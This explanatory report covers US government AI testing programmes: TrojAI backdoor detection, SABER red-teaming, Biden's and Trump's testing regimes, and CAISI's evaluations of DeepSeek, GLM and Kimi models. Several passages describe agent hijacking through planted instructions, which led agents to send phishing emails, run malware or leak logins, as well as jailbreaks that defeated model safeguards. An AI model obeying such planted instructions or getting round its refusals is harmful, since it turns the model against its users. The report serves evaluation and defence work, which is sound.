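Half of the models in TrojAI were poisoned, which is useful for comparing detectors but probably far from what a buyer would meet. Suppose an agency has 1,000 models, of which 10 contain a backdoor, and a detector that catches 90 per cent of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. It flags 9 of the 10 poisoned models. It also flags 99 of the 990 clean ones. The share of alarms that are true is therefore

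9 ÷ (9 + 99) ≈ 8.3 per cent

If 500 of the thousand models were poisoned, the same detector would give 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 90 per cent of its alarms would be right. Its ROC-AUC would be the same in both cases, so an official who saw only that score could easily expect 90 per cent of alarms to be right in the first case too.

The detector would still be worth running. Of the 892 models it passes, one would be poisoned, or about 0.1 per cent, compared with 1 per cent before the test. The agency could run its slower and more expensive checks on 108 models instead of 1,000. The detector's makers should work first on reducing false alarms, because cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 per cent would remove about 89 of them, while catching the tenth poisoned model would add only one true alarm.

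A second detector could also help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 8 true and 10 false alarms would remain after both tests. But independence is a strong assumption, since a natural shortcut in a clean model could set off both detectors. Still, TrojAI's testers found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests that different methods make at least partly different mistakes.

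The agency must then decide what to do with a flagged model. It can throw the model away, which is expensive if the model took months to train, or try to repair it. TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity, which multiplies the proportional fall in the trigger's success rate by the share of normal accuracy that the model keeps. Suppose a trigger worked 95 per cent of the time before the repair and 19 per cent after it, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 90 to 81 per cent:

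(0.95 − 0.19) ÷ 0.95 × (0.81 ÷ 0.90) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

On image recognisers, one team reached a fidelity of 0.97, compared with 0.52 for deleting suspicious weights. But testers can calculate fidelity only because they planted the trigger and know what it is. An agency repairing a real model does not have that knowledge, and Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

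### The AI Cyber Challenge

A flaw in ordinary software is much easier to confirm than a backdoor, because an investigator can often supply an input that crashes the program. DARPA relied on this in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built autonomous systems that searched widely used open-source software for security flaws and wrote repairs. The organisers planted flaws in real code, so they knew some of the right answers in advance and could test whether a repair removed the flaw without breaking the program.

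Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. DARPA announced that their systems had found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied repairs for 11. The planted flaws make it possible to estimate how much a system misses. Nobody knows how many real flaws the code contained, so no such estimate exists for them, but finding some shows that the systems could detect more than planted flaws.

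The format also makes false alarms easier to filter out. If a system reports 99 flaws that do not exist, a computer can discard most of them by running the supposed attacks and finding that they fail. Backdoor detectors have no equally good check, because a trigger that works may still be one that nobody planted. The competition therefore suited a task with unusually clear right answers. It measured how well the systems could find and repair flaws in code, but gave little information about whether an enemy could deceive or sabotage the systems themselves.

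### AIQ and the search for guarantees

Competitions and benchmarks measure performance on a chosen set of tasks. A model that answers 950 of 1,000 arithmetic questions correctly scores 95 per cent, but the score does not show which questions it will get wrong next or whether it can handle longer numbers. In 2024 DARPA announced Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), a programme to look for something stronger than test scores. Its manager, Patrick Shafto, presented the problem as mathematical in DARPA (2024).

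A guarantee would cover a whole class of questions. For example, a model might be guaranteed, under stated conditions, to get at most one sum in 10,000 wrong for any numbers of up to 20 digits. The guarantee would rest on a mathematical argument about the model as well as a sample of its answers. The programme's hypothesis is that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, will make such guarantees possible. In its call for proposals, DARPA set out three levels for attempting this: single problems, classes of problems, and what it called natural classes. It also acknowledged that methods for guaranteeing what an AI system can do, and when, "do not currently exist".

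NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* explains that AIQ divides the work between teams that develop the theory and teams that test it at scale. One of the testers is the software company Kitware. Its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (December 2025) describes a $3.7 million contract to build an evaluation toolkit and lead the programme's testing.

The guarantees of provable defences against adversarial examples are correct, but they cover only changes so small that an attacker can make larger ones unnoticed. A guarantee about a language model could fail in the same way if it held only for questions much tidier than those soldiers ask. A fair test of AIQ would be whether its methods predict failures on new tasks better than an ordinary benchmark score does.

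In a separate programme called CLARA, DARPA wants to make AI easier to verify by changing how developers build it. It combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from explicit rules. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* explains that machine learning alone is difficult to explain and verify, which has slowed its use in critical military systems. A reviewer could check the rules directly, but the learned part would still need testing on examples.

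### SABER's red team in the field

Most attacks on AI have taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can often see inside the model. A sticker that fools a camera at three metres in good light may not work on a muddy vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour. In March 2025 DARPA began a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to test whether such attacks work outside the laboratory. Its manager, the army officer Nathaniel Bastian, told prospective contractors in his slides that "operational AI red-teaming does not exist" (Bastian 2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*).

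SABER is to build one such red team as a model for others. The hypothesis is that a team with the latest techniques and tools, and tested procedures for combining them, can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. The four groups of techniques are physical changes to the surroundings, adversarial AI, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. Bastian argues that the team should combine them because an enemy would. For example, jamming might cut a drone off from its operator and leave it dependent on a camera that a painted pattern can mislead.

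He also thinks that testers have concentrated too much on the model. His slides mark eight points where someone could interfere with a system, including the scenery that its cameras record for training, the sensors, the database and the link that carries the model's output. SABER covers only attacks that affect the AI, so it includes a cyberattack that corrupts what the vehicle's camera sees but not one that switches off the engine.

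The red team's first target is a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain, and the second is a drone. The vehicle's makers try to raise its average speed while the red team tries to lower it. The drone is measured by how often it completes a reconnaissance or strike mission. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments of at least a week at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The red team will work with different amounts of inside knowledge, from full access to the system to almost none, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). This matters because an attack that requires the model's weights is less dangerous than one that an enemy can carry out from the roadside without them.

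Bastian's slides define the red team's effectiveness as

*R* = 1 ÷ (θ_P·*P* + θ_T·*T* + θ_C·*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to be comparable, and the three θ weights add up to one. If a vehicle that normally averages 20 kilometres an hour averages 10 under attack, *P* is 0.5. If *T* and *C* are also 0.5 and the weights are equal, *R* is 2. DARPA aims to raise *R* by 40 per cent by the last experiment of each exercise, which in this example means raising it to 2.8.

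The team could meet the goal without slowing the vehicle any further. If *P* stays at 0.5 while *T* and *C* fall to about 0.29, *R* reaches 2.8. That result would matter, because an enemy is most likely to use cheap, quick attacks, but it would not mean that the attacks had become more damaging. Readers will need to see *P*, *T* and *C* separately. The goal also compares the team with its own first attempt, so some of the improvement may come from practice on the same vehicle.

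The programme covers AI that classifies or detects things and excludes language models. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian explained that industry already red-teams its own language models but pays little attention to older kinds of machine learning on the battlefield. The programme's red team looks for weaknesses and reports them to the system's makers, but the programme does not include improving the system's defences.

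SABER has not yet produced public results. It is scheduled to last 24 months, with four months of preparation, two exercises and a short final stage to write up procedures. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) set a deadline of 6 May 2025 for proposals, so the programme cannot finish on that schedule before May 2027. The programme's page, DARPA's *SABER*, still says that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Some findings may never be made public, because participants in the exercises need at least a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

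### From research to routine testing

Tools have moved into military use more easily than defences. The CDAO has GARD's software and can adapt it for other offices, and anyone can download the public versions. TrojAI left its models and a working method for testing detectors on hidden examples. Its final report recommends that organisations set up a dedicated AI red team or certification body, which suggests that few were routinely checking models for backdoors.

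The rules for testing and securing AI have developed faster than the means to carry them out. The operational test office's 2024 manual requires testers to attack military AI, and Congress has since legislated on poisoning and tampering. But according to Bastian's March 2025 slides, the Pentagon had no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, no testing ground where they could combine physical and digital attacks, and no adequate tools for operational work. A programme office could therefore meet the manual's requirement with a laboratory test that gives little indication of how a system would perform under attack in the field.

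SABER may narrow that gap for vehicles and drones, and the operational test office is one of its partners. Neither the 2024 manual nor SABER covers chatbots. AIQ covers generative AI, but it is still developing the mathematics that a test procedure might one day be based on.

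## The first division of labour between civilian and defence testers, 2023 to January 2025

In 2023 the White House decided that the most capable commercial chatbots mattered to national security, whoever used them. The government had a good idea early on of what radar and GPS could do because they came out of defence programmes, but large language models came from private companies, which held much of the computing power and expertise. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) describes a shift in the field that happened "mostly outside of Government". An official who wanted to know whether a new model could help someone break into a power company's network had to ask the model's developer, and the developer might not know.

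### Reports on large training runs

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters (learned weights), works in many settings, and is good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Examples of these tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if its maker has added safeguards, which makes sense because users often find ways around them.

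The order required the Commerce Department to make developers of such models report their training plans, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so the order used computing power to decide who had to report. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the rule covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full theoretical speed, would reach the main training threshold in

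10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

At 40 per cent of that speed, it would need 29 days. The reporting rules would therefore cover any single site that could produce a reportable model in about a month. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since a company with a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model while staying under the reporting threshold.

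The order did not clearly require companies to run any tests. Until NIST published its guidance on red-teaming, the order required companies to report only the results of any tests they had already run for certain dangers, including biological weapons, software flaws and self-replication. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, nevertheless described the order as imposing both testing and reporting requirements.

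The Mercatus Center also drew attention to the order's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which it called a Cold War-era law. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure goods needed for national defence. The objection was that the order stretched the act to cover companies that might never sell the military anything. In the order's favour, it required information from these companies but did not require them to get permission to train or release a model.

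### Access by agreement

Executive Order 14110 gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, and the Commerce Department then set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to develop and run tests. Testing a model directly is much more informative than reading a company's report on its own tests. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to each company's major new models before and after release. It would also suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

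The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Either company could withhold a model, or hand it over too late for a thorough test. But they had reasons to cooperate. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted a growing push for regulation, including a controversial bill in California. The companies may have seen a working voluntary system as a good argument against compulsory rules.

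### Who would test what

Executive Order 14110 had also called for a memorandum on how the government should use AI for national security and respond to adversaries' use of it, as Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024 as National Security Memorandum 25. The memorandum is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, and has a classified annex. The unclassified text divided the testing of commercial models by subject and level of secrecy.

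| Tester | Subject | Setting | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, models acting autonomously | Unclassified | Seek tests of at least two models before release by 22 April 2025 |
| NSA | Help with offensive cyber operations | Classified | Be able to test by 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department, mainly its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Both | Seek to be able to test by 21 February 2025; finish first evaluations by 22 April |
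| Energy and Homeland Security departments with the institute | Biological and chemical weapons | Classified | Plan by 22 May 2025; pilot project at the Energy Department by 21 July |

The NSA was to run quick, systematic tests through its AI Security Center, founded in 2023. The NNSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model after receiving it at a suitable classification level. It was to test the model as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow subject. Testing after fine-tuning matters because someone who steals a model, or downloads one with published weights, can fine-tune it too.

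Classified biological and chemical tests were further off. The plan for them had to consider how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development. This is difficult because testing how well a model helps someone design a pathogen may involve doing part of the design.

The institute and the Energy Department each had to report their findings to the president within 270 days and then at least once a year. Both also had to say how adequate their methods were.

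### A civilian front door

The memorandum made the institute the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. According to a White House fact sheet in the American Presidency Project archive, it did so because the institute had technical experts who understood a quickly changing technology, and because it could bring in the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the Energy Department.

The arrangement also spared companies from dealing with several agencies, each with its own security rules. Unclassified tests avoid the secrecy that keeps a company's engineers and outside researchers from checking results. Some companies may also prefer to give an unreleased model to a standards agency rather than to one whose work includes breaking into foreign networks.

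Classified testing was still necessary for questions that civilians could not safely ask. An NSA tester can compare a model's plan for an attack with methods that the government knows about but has not disclosed. It is then difficult to give the company a useful answer. Agencies had 30 days to share test results with the institute, subject to the rules on classified information, and the institute was to pass on serious findings and advice to the developer. If a finding depended on a secret technique, the institute might be able to tell the company that a problem existed without explaining how to reproduce it.

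### Rules for the government's own use

Agencies, not the institute, were responsible for judging AI that the government wanted to use for national security. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), required them to do this. It covered AI in national security systems, which are the government information systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or similar purposes.

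The framework prohibited agencies from using AI for some purposes outright, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, inferring someone's religion from biometric data alone, or removing humans from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Other prohibitions depended on testing. An agency could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the AI had undergone "rigorous testing and assurance" and trained staff oversaw the estimates.

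A use was high-impact if AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to security, rights or safety. Examples included labelling someone a suspected terrorist and running malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight. Within 180 days, agencies had to start assessing the risks of these systems, testing them in realistic conditions and, where feasible, having someone outside the development team evaluate them.

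An agency that wanted software to flag possible terrorists among visa applicants, for example, had to check whether the training data suited that task, or get an adequate description of the data if the supplier would not share it. It also had to look for large differences in accuracy between demographic groups and train its staff not to defer to the software. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the software. The agency made that judgement itself, and the framework set no maximum error rate. Autonomous weapons stayed under Directive 3000.09.

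### The first joint tests

On 20 November 2024 the institute announced the TRAINS Taskforce to carry out the cooperation set out in the memorandum. Its first members included the Pentagon's AI office, the NSA, the Energy Department's laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Homeland Security with its cyber agency, CISA. They planned joint red-teaming and risk assessments on subjects including conventional military capabilities, which the memorandum had not listed for the institute. By May 2026 the group had grown to more than ten agencies, according to NIST.

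The institute had already begun testing with its British counterpart. The two examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that the Claude results were the first the two institutes had shared from parallel pre-release tests. Each institute ran its own tests, and the companies saw the initial findings before release.

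In the cyber tests, the models worked as agents, able to use software tools over many steps. At each step, the testing program gave the model its task and a record of what it had done so far. The model proposed a command, and the program ran it in an isolated environment and added the result to the record. The US institute used 40 public hacking challenges in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text, and allowed ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 steps per attempt. The two institutes' report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) counted a challenge as solved if any attempt worked. This is reasonable because a real attacker can often try again and can tell when an attack has succeeded.

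The upgraded Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges, one fewer than the best of the older models. In the second report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that o1 solved 18 (45 per cent) and the best comparison models 14 (35 per cent). Each score had a standard error of about eight percentage points, so the gap looks inconclusive on its own. However, all the models faced the same challenges, and o1 solved every one that any other model did, plus four that a model with 14 successes did not. If the two were equally good, the chance that o1 would win all four challenges on which they differed would be about one in 16. This suggests that o1 was better but does not establish it. No model in either test solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

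These scores probably understate what the models could do. The institutes spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and the early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its output. It also kept solving challenges after the other models had levelled off, so the 100-step limit may have stopped it from solving more.

In biology, Claude did worse than human experts on most sets of multiple-choice research questions, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when the testers gave it specialist software. The UK institute, although a civilian body, did not publish its biology findings on either model.

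The clearest warning came from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which reported that publicly available jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, defeated Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* described this and the biology results as alarming. The institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other models and that a company may have further protections outside the model. They did not test o1's safeguards, and the version of o1 they had lacked some of the protections planned for release.

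The o1 test shows how defence and civilian testers could work together outside a classified facility. Specialists from the NSA and CISA read records of the models' hacking attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with biology, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

Both technical reports include a warning not to treat the results as a sign that a model is safe to release. The results were mainly useful for comparing models. If a new model does about as well as models that the public has used for months, its release is less likely to bring a sudden new danger. The institute was small for so wide a job, and it acknowledged that it had worked in a limited period with finite resources. It needed more time and money to reach stronger conclusions.

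### Testing for nuclear risk

In April 2024, before the memorandum, the NNSA started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether the model would give out dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The NNSA later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same pilot. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much dangerous information either model could provide.

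The work did produce a safeguard that Anthropic could describe in public. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave the company a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or ordinary. The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts based on examples from the agency. It caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was 96.2 per cent accurate overall, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*.

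These figures show that the test differed greatly from real use. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so if *p* is the share of prompts that were harmful,

(1 − 0.948) × *p* = 1 − 0.962, so *p* ≈ 0.73

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, so a set of 300 would have contained only about 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms among those 80, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.7 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Because nuclear conversations of any kind are rare among Claude's users, most alarms in real use could be false, as with the backdoor detectors.

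When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of its real traffic, the classifier raised some false alarms by flagging conversations about news from the Middle East. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. These results are better evidence than the artificial test, but they do not show how many real attempts the classifier misses.

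### The change of president

Axios reported in November 2024 that it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive under the Trump administration. Every deadline in National Security Memorandum 25 for building or using the new testing capabilities fell after Biden left office on 20 January 2025. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 that day through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service. The memorandum remained in force until Trump replaced it in June 2026 without a comparable framework, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The institute and the task force also survived. But the compulsory part of the system was in the revoked order, so a company that declined to have its model tested no longer had to send the government its own test results.

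## The civilian testing centre turns to national security, 2025 to mid-2026

On 3 June 2025, a little more than four months after President Trump took office, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. In late May the administration was still planning to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and an early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same duties as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

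### What the new mandate kept and dropped

CAISI kept most of the institute's duties. Under the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), it stayed inside NIST and remained the industry's main contact for testing. It could still sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests and write guidelines on securing AI. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that standards would no longer limit innovators, but also that their products would still meet national security standards. Carvao (2025), a commentator at the Harvard Kennedy School, found this somewhat contradictory. Lutnick's complaint also exaggerated the power of an institute whose testing agreements were voluntary.

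The mandate changed what the centre looks for. It directs CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It does not define "demonstrable" or mention models that act autonomously, which Biden's memorandum had included. Testers can show today that a model writes working attack code, but it is much harder to show that a future model might escape its developers' control.

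CAISI now also compares American AI with that of adversaries, tracks how widely people use foreign models, and checks those models for backdoors and foreign influence. The Commerce Department told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That job gives CAISI a stake in how its comparisons of American and Chinese products turn out, so outsiders have good reason to check its methods.

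In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan assigned CAISI specific tasks under its mandate. CAISI was to build and update national security evaluations with national security agencies and research institutions. The plan also called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, a task NIST shares with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. NIST (2026) lists both among its tasks under the plan, along with publishing evaluations of Chinese frontier models "as appropriate". Those evaluations are to check whether the models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points. The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its general guide to managing AI risk.

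### Inside the DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first major evaluation under the plan on 30 September 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1) against four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

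DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could run the models on its own machines instead of using the company's service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). This keeps the test questions away from the developer, but the results may not match what users of DeepSeek's own app experience, since a company can add filters around a model.

The capability tests worked much like those on Claude and o1. The scores below are percentages from a later NIST report, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which lists them for comparison.

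| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

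Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The results support that for hacking, where V3.1 came last of the four models, but not for the other subjects. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on the science and mathematics tests shown here. It also beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the comparison with published weights, on six of the eight capability tests in the later list. A company that wanted to run a model on its own servers couldn't choose GPT-5, so its American option in the comparison was gpt-oss, and whether gpt-oss or V3.1 was better depended on the task.

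The security tests checked whether someone could make the model act against its user. One method was agent hijacking, or planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads. CAISI had developed its approach with AgentDojo, software from the university ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. According to NIST, testers give the agent simulated tools and an ordinary task in one of these settings, then see whether a planted instruction diverts it.

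Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, some sent phishing emails, ran malware or passed on users' login details. NIST's summary gives only the ratio, so the size of the problem is unclear. If the rate for American models were 0.1 per cent, the rate for R1-0528 would be 1.2 per cent, a modest problem, but a 5 per cent rate would imply 60 per cent for R1-0528, making the agent unusable for handling email.

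CAISI also combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. The gap is too large to be explained by the wording of the requests. But it is weaker evidence about misuse than it seems, because anyone who downloads a model's weights, whether gpt-oss or DeepSeek, can retrain or edit the model until it stops refusing. The hijacking result matters more to an honest buyer, who does not want to remove the model's defences.

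The report also found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025, which helps explain why the government wanted the comparison. Obeying instructions in a stranger's email shows that a model is badly defended, but neither that nor the report's other findings showed that DeepSeek had planted a backdoor.

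### How far behind are the Chinese models?

CAISI's later reports turned a collection of scores into an estimate of the gap in months. The method comes from school testing, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. CAISI computes the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks for the date when American models reached the same ability as the model being evaluated.

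In April 2026 it applied the method to DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a rescaled version of θ, V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task were about

10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14 times V4's

CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 to be level with GPT-5 and about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek had reported figures that put V4 level with models only two months old. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

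Private tests explain much of the disagreement. In one of them, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another language. V4 scored 44 per cent, compared with 60 for Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5. Public questions often end up in training data, but developers can't train on questions they have never seen. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes it harder to pick tests that favour one side.

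The eight months are an average across very different gaps, since V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but trailed it by 14 points in hacking. V4's hacking score was also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only a subset of the tasks and used the statistical model to fill in the rest. The report also found that V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result that an agency simply wanting American products to win would have had reason to leave out.

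CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), covered a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The report judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable model with published weights at its release. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December 2025, and in cyber skills it matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a test called ExploitBench, a model receives a version of part of the Chrome browser with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 reached 21 per cent of the possible milestones, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 57 per cent for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model on limited release.

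The hijacking results had changed a great deal since DeepSeek. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran a program that keeps generating new attacks tailored to the model, and GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these longer than other models with published weights, but not as long as the closed American models. As with the defences in DARPA's research, GLM-5.2 looked safer against the fixed list of attacks than in the adaptive test.

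GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how testers phrased the request. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added known jailbreaks. But it attempted all ten exploit-building tasks, because those tasks never mention a malicious purpose, which an attacker could also leave out. In biology, it answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

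CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, within a week of its release on 16 July 2026. The table shows the main cyber results from NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with ExploitBench averages as reported by The Decoder.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
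| ExploitBench tasks, out of 41, with full control of the program | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score here is three points higher than in CAISI's report a few days earlier, which gave a standard error of 0.9. A discrepancy of this size makes small gaps between models on this test uncertain, but it is far too small to account for the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The network was easier to attack because it had no active defenders and a deliberately planted route in. However, each attempt stopped at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, so a patient attacker with a larger budget might do better.

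By September the leader had changed again. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable model with published weights. In the paper's own simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests.

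### The agreements of May 2026

Outsiders cannot repeat most of CAISI's tests of American models. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024, so the agreements now cover five major developers, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* noted. The new agreements give the government access to models before release and allow further tests afterwards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the parties renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan.

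Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This makes the capability tests more informative, because a model that refuses to write an exploit gets the same score as one that doesn't know how. Testing an unprotected model doesn't show how well the public version resists misuse, so CAISI has to test that separately. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters to measure their skills and switched the filters back on to measure refusals.

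The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST's wording only permits such testing. CAISI's own mandate still covers unclassified evaluations, but a specialist with access to secret material can now examine the same model under the same agreement. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the agreements and called CAISI the right place for such work, while intelligence agencies were arguing that month that they should do it.

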